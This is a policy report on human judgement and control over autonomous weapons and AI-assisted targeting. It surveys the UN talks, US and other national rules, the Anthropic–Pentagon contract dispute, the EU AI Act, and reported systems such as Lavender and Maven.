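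**Area, time and number of engagements.** Under the December draft, states should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. In the last week the chair, In den Bosch, proposed deleting the number of attacks from this list. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while the ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted the item restored. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered it, but argued that making people reauthorise a weapon after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep it in line with their intentions. Norway's argument seems right, because a weapon permitted to search ten square kilometres for two hours might attack once or forty times. China wanted to keep only the types of target, arguing that different battles call for different measures.

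**Changes to the mission.** The December draft would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during operation. Israel objected that a lawful update might occur within preset limits with no person involved at that moment, and proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL. This would have replaced the requirement for human intervention with a restatement of existing law. The clause survived in some form, since Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) of the final text still allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself.

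**Predictability and explainability.** The December draft had no clause on either. By July, paragraph 39(c) required a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement the ICRC considered essential. Human Rights Watch says the final report contains none of the four, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. An operator may now be expected to anticipate what a weapon will do, even though nothing in these elements expressly requires the manufacturer to make its behaviour explainable.

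The final report also omits earlier references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The December draft would have required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. Removing that requirement shifts attention back to the operator, although engineers may have made the most important choices before the operator uses the weapon.

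**Automation bias and training.** The December draft included requests for states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", for understandable interfaces, and for training in the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions. It is unclear whether these clauses remain in the report. Human Rights Watch do not list them among the deletions, and In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report contains "a broad range of risk mitigation measures". Both accounts are consistent with the clauses remaining, but neither mentions automation bias or training.

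These were still recommendations in December, and the training they described was in understanding the machine. The draft did not recommend that armed forces maintain the skills people need to assess a target without it. An operator could know exactly how often the software confuses lorries with rocket launchers and still be unable to tell them apart in a photograph.

### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"?

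The fiercest argument of the last week was over In den Bosch's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". "Human" can apply to both nouns in the old wording but only to "judgement" in the new one, which could allow the control to come from something other than a person. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, records the arguments.

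Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could be taken to require that somebody keep controlling the system while it runs. Israel holds that people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate the system.

The United Kingdom gave a different reason. It described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that an army needs to comply with the law. Humans must still make the legal judgements, such as weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Controls on the weapon itself, or on where and how a force uses it, then put those judgements into effect.

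Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Pakistan later warned that if the text attaches "human" only to judgement, somebody could conclude that a machine can control itself. Pakistan's delegate said that people limit where and for how long a weapon operates, set its target profile and keep the ability to switch it off, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". Pakistan also wanted judgement to come before control, because judgement determines what the law requires and control makes that judgement effective.

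Pakistan's worry had some basis. Finland told the same meeting that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off an attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can still do so. That may be a useful safeguard, but it is hardly human control unless someone has decided in advance when the weapon should abort and has good reason to expect that it will.

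Up to this point the two sides are closer than they sound. If software keeps a weapon inside a valley, Britain would be right to call that a technical control, and Pakistan would be right to reply that a person chose the valley. The two sides disagree more seriously about what people must be able to do after activating the weapon, as the argument over the next sentence of the draft showed.

In den Bosch had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. Pakistan feared that such a determination would replace control. A state that decided beforehand, in good faith, that its weapon would behave lawfully would have met the requirement, however little it could restrain the weapon. Israel objected to the same words for the opposite reason, arguing that IHL requires a lawful outcome but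 not a human determination for each use.

Ireland wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgement throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as meaning that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. It pointed to the duty of constant care in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which may require a new assessment when circumstances change.

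Singapore is right about the last few seconds, but Norway's version would require a ship's crew to be able to take the gun out of automatic mode when the ship approaches a busy air route, not to weigh up each incoming missile. The crew would normally have far more than a few seconds to switch modes.

The ICRC took a position between these two. It said IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but agreed with several states that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC does not regard this as a new rule, because users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. A commander who sends an anti-tank weapon into an empty valley for half an hour might control its effects without any radio link. An operator might lack that control even with a live video link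 if nobody can foresee how the weapon will behave.

This answers Israel's complaint about continuous supervision but does not support its wish to remove the human determination, because somebody still has to consider the particular attack. The ICRC also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should extend to action and not stop at a determination.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures under this heading were obligations. The ICRC saw them as a minimum, already worded so generally that the draft set no maximum area or time. Israel called them practical tools and wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Canada also did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Pakistan preferred to make them mandatory but accepted the chair's wording. Norway praised that wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. It would let a commander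 follow every measure or very few of them, and each side could claim that the text supported its view.

States adopted the new word order, "control and human judgement". Türkiye, which joined the consensus on the final evening, stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and requires no constant direct control. It added that each "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has. The wording therefore matters mainly as a starting point for the next round. A future treaty that copied it would require human judgement but leave states to argue about whether control must also be human.

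### The prohibitions the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but argued that a treaty would have to do more than restate existing law. It proposed two additions in its working paper.

One proposed rule would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful in principle, even though a tank has a crew, because its target profile describes the vehicle. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them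 even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike a requisitioned bus, a warship is very unlikely to become a civilian object during an attack. The December draft contained a looser version, which limited use to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", but the July draft dropped it.

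Together the two rules would remove many of the cases in which a sensor has to substitute for human judgement, but they would not affect most decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon could not attack a house used as a command post, because the house is a military target only through its use. An officer could still approve a strike on the house if software suggested it.

A serious objection to the second rule is that it forbids some lawful attacks, because IHL allows force against buildings and vehicles that the enemy is using. The ICRC would probably accept that restriction, since armies could still attack such targets if a person chose them. Israel and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient without new rules. The July draft included neither of the ICRC's rules. On 3 December, after the November conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed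 the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report recommended that the parties to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, consider and endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue. It did not recommend negotiating a treaty. Ten days before the conference opened, the German parliament's research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition (Deutscher Bundestag, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, 2026).

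Even so, support for negotiations was growing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in early September, including 70 parties to the CCW, which are entitled to take part in its decisions. Halfway through the conference, 98 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the remaining disputes.

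At the same preparatory meeting, Russia had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. It called human control important for complying with IHL but would leave its form to each state. Ziegler (2026), citing a Swissinfo report in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, writes that the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. In the GGE, however, the United States had accepted that people should put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including by measures taken before a weapon is used.

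The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November without agreement on treaty negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

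The parties adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ministry has a point, because the group's new mandate is to write an instrument, whereas its old one was to formulate elements of one. But the group still needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can hold up the text and any recommendation to make it binding. They have less reason to compromise than the treaty's supporters, since they regard existing law as sufficient or oppose new binding rules, and they lose little from a delay.

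The supporters could try to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A treaty made that way could be stricter and agreed faster, and could include the ICRC's prohibitions, but it would bind only the states that joined. Under the CCW's consensus rule, states have produced a weaker text, but Russia, the United States, China and Israel all allowed it to pass. Russia has said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

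## What do national rules, EU law and supplier contracts require?

The UN talks have produced no binding rules, so armed forces work under existing law and their own policies. The best-known of these policies is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revises a policy from 2012. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

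The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of August 2018 called it a flexible term, because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a drone defence system, which may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city.

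### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgement. The directive also defines autonomous weapons in the usual way and sets out a procedure for approving them, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

Commanders can instead exercise their judgement beforehand, when they decide where and when to use the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for input. This is why American delegates in Geneva could reject the term "human control" and propose "good faith human judgement and care".

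Under the directive, only weapons classed as "operator-supervised" must let an operator stop an engagement. For other weapons, it requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not expressly require that anyone be able to recall a weapon in flight. The Lieber Institute's reading of the standard is stronger than this text, holding that in practice people must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary.

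All this is close to Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive (Scharre 2023) and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review.

### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

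Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they look for evidence that training and displays work, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can require a new review.

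Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects.
- Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and fire only at objects.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

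Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the design standard. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would normally be exempt, while a weapon like the Harpy, which chooses which radar to attack, would need approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same place as the UN experts did in September 2026, based on whether the operator chooses a specific group of targets or only a type of target.

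Under the directive, the officer who approves a strike on a house after 20 seconds would not trigger a senior review. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the house, and the definition allows software to find, suggest and rank targets if the operator keeps the final decision. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system. Scrutiny therefore depends on whether a person selects the target, and hardly at all on how well placed that person is to make the choice.

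The directive is stricter on training than the UN's December 2025 draft, which only made recommendations. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement with a system, and must periodically review that training. The training covers what the system can do, how it fails and how to use it, but operators don't have to show that they could assess a target without the system.

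It is hard to know how much the review has restrained anybody. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a finding by Congress's research service that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since demanded annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver, but the details may not become public. The reviews may be strict, but "appropriate" is such a flexible standard that its meaning depends on decisions in individual cases, which outsiders have no good way to assess.

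The 2023 revision did not settle this. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flow chart, a working group and nine pages, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

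The memorandum hints at what an updated directive might emphasise. It calls for faster adoption of AI, for reliable and controllable systems, and for commanders who remain accountable. It does not mention human judgement, and its one reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors disregard it. The updated directive could still keep the old standard, since the memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to drop it.

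A Senate committee wants to put the standard into law and define it in more detail. The draft defence bill it finished on 10 June would require systems to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. Read strictly, it would go further than the directive, because a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch would probably not comply. Yet the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress can still change or drop the bill's terms.

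### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's 2022 policy paper on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee pointed out Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes that assurance hard to check.

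China says that weapons should stay under human control, but the ban it proposed in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks covers only weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would not be banned, even if nobody ever had time to use the switch. China has not published a review procedure comparable to the American one.

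Russia would let each state decide what form human control takes. Its papers for the UN talks give some examples: the machine's reliability, an operator's ability to intervene, and limits on targets, time and area. Reliability is an odd thing to count as human control. A reliable weapon does what its designers intended, but that helps little if a commander sends it to the wrong place or the situation changes.

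These policies all accept limits set in advance as a form of control or judgement, and none requires a person to approve every attack. The United States differs mainly in that it has published who must approve a weapon and what they must check.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

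The 2022 pledge covers the information that leads to a decision, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision. Suppose a warning system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, but on the basis of a false warning from software. Keeping people involved in checking the warning would do more to prevent such a launch than reserving the final order for the president.

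American rules are less settled than these statements suggest. Guidance accompanying Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI barred government bodies from using AI to remove the human from critical steps in nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier one "and associated guidance", apparently including that prohibition. The new memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may deal with the subject. Congress had separately declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

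The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict military AI through their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeal court's opinion.

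In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War), told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

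Anthropic set its limits because it considered AI not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons and believed that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The limit on weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which allows such weapons if they pass review. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon would decide when AI was reliable enough.

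The Pentagon feared that a supplier could fail it during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

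Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the designations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

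On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which covers Claude's use in the department's own systems, including by contractors. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 procurement law without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had stated that it has no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

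Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The judge warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon had a fair reason to want a different supplier. Commanders need to know that the software they rely on will work, and there is a good democratic argument against letting a company decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But the department could have acted on that concern by not renewing a contract. The designation also pressures other suppliers, who now know they may be penalized for insisting on limits stricter than the government's own.

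Trump's June memorandum adds to that pressure by requiring agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. Many observers see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic case, which Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss as background to the memorandum.

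On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force.

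### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The agreement permits lawful uses and, the Lieber Institute notes, refers to existing policy requirements for human control. According to the terms OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

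The clause sounds like Anthropic's prohibition but probably restricts much less. It depends on Directive 3000.09, which does not require human control over each attack, so the clause cannot require it either. OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need software on board. Running only in the cloud may keep the models out of a missile, but a program that proposes houses as targets to an officer can run in a data centre.

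Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. The Information reported in April that Google's agreement says its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If that report is right, the oversight clause is a statement of principle that Google has little power to enforce.

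### The EU's rule for civilian AI

EU law is more specific about what human oversight involves, but only for civilian uses. The AI Act of 2024 places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess asylum claims or decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, the companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

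- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

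If a caseworker had 20 seconds to approve a program's recommendation to refuse an asylum claim, the speed alone would not break the Act, which sets no minimum time. But the program would probably fall short of Article 14 if its screen showed a score and nothing to help the caseworker interpret it, and the employer would breach Article 26 if it gave the caseworker no authority to disagree. The Act gives no equivalent protection to the officer looking at the house.

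The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates it. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion makes some sense, since a rule written for recruitment software would suit a missile defence system poorly. But international law contains no express duty to guard against automation bias, and the UN draft only recommended one. A facial recognition program may therefore have to meet Article 14 at an airport but not on a battlefield, where a false match can be fatal.

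The civilian duty has also been delayed. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

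Even then, the Act will not directly address deskilling. Article 26 requires competence but does not require employers to test whether their staff can still judge a case without the system. A caseworker who has read the system's recommendations for ten years may understand automation bias but no longer be able to assess an asylum claim alone.

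## What do people do when AI proposes the targets?

Most of these rules rely on a person who is free to reject what the software proposes. Armed forces keep their targeting records secret, so it is hard to find out how people use that freedom in war. Public knowledge comes from official statements, insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously, and mostly unpublished investigations. It helps to compare the cases by asking who judged the target, what information and how much time they had, and what power they had to refuse.

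### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military acknowledges using Habsora, also called the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 the military described the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification of the target. A complete match is a poor measure of human judgement, because it would result from either perfect software or an analyst who approved everything. A former intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation called Habsora "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, has said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

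Lavender reportedly proposes people as targets. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, the software started from data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for features these members shared, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be members too. Abraham's examples of such features, being in a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, come from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Somebody then had to decide which scores made a person a target. At its longest, the list held as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that when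 the army defined a militant more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

Before relying on the list, staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent correct. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers general approval to use it. From then on, the sources said, nobody had to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had marked a person. One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings have no women.

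At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The officers knew roughly how many mistakes to expect but had no way to find most of them. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had taken over a militant's old phone, two errors that the sources mention.

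The 10 per cent figure is rough. It comes from one sample, depends on who counts as a militant, and would probably rise if the army accepted lower scores. It also doesn't show how many people died because the software wrongly listed them.

A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a listed man came home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that a long time could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that the army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left. They also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Setting a fixed allowance like this means judging proportionality before anyone has looked at the individual case.

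On this account, an intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds judging each target, knowing little more than a name. The officer could refuse but had almost no basis for doing so, with even less information than the officer had in the example of the house approved in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military rejected most of this. In a statement the *Guardian* published with its report, the military said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It added that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, and require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

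An earlier talk by an Israeli officer casts doubt on the first of these denials. In February 2023 a colonel from Unit 8200 told a conference at Tel Aviv University that the unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of Hamas who shared features with known ones, and that people made the decisions. Israel therefore seems to have had software of this kind before the war, and the main dispute is over how officers used it once the war began. The sources and the military could both be right about that, because the rules may require an independent examination that officers don't have time to do. No public inquiry appears to have tested either account.

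### How a target passes through Maven

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built around Project Maven's image recognition. The most detailed description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

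Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher. Image recognition draws a box around it and suggests a label, which an analyst confirms or corrects. If a user then selects the launcher as a target, the software ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says people used to move each detection by hand between eight or nine systems.

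In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Military Times cites an accuracy of about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are some years old, and the software has improved a great deal since.

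Maven could plausibly give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes of work got three minutes of analysis. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. With the tenfold gain alone, staff who handled ten times as many targets would have ten minutes for each, and could spend all of it on analysis. If the two gains multiply and staff handle fifty times as many targets, each target gets two minutes, less than the three minutes of analysis it got before. Whether Maven adds to human judgement or reduces it therefore depends on how many more targets commanders ask for.

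The first American strikes publicly linked to Maven came in February 2024, in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that staff had used image recognition to find possible threats. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, records reports of up to three civilian deaths in these strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. This doesn't prove that the software picked a wrong target, since a strike on the right target can also hurt bystanders.

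### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Since late 2024, Maven has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it summarise documents, or use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections.

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that they had used Claude to plan the raid and that Anthropic learned of this only afterwards. A company official said Anthropic was mainly worried that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. There is no public account of what the planners asked Claude or how they checked its answers, so none of the four questions can be answered for this raid.

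Much more has come out about the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Claude's work. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, read the damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder states that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, mainly scanning and summarising documents. Albergotti adds that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets,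 not for fixed sites it identified long ago.

Even the smaller part could affect a decision. If a summary leaves out the one document that mentions a clinic, the officer who reads it will not know to ask about the clinic.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. RTÉ also quotes him as saying that AI can turn work that took hours or even days "into seconds". Both statements can be true, but neither specifies how long a person spends on a target.

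A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time spent on each review, because many people work in parallel and much of the work on fixed targets happened long before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, with scrutiny by military lawyers. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Analysts, lawyers and a commander all help judge these targets. They have far more than 20 seconds to do so, and any doubt can lead to a further check.

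Targets found during the war have no such history. A former senior official told Defense One that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared list and starts demanding new targets. After three weeks, American forces were still attacking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. Nobody has published how long people spent reviewing the new targets.

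### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but it has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

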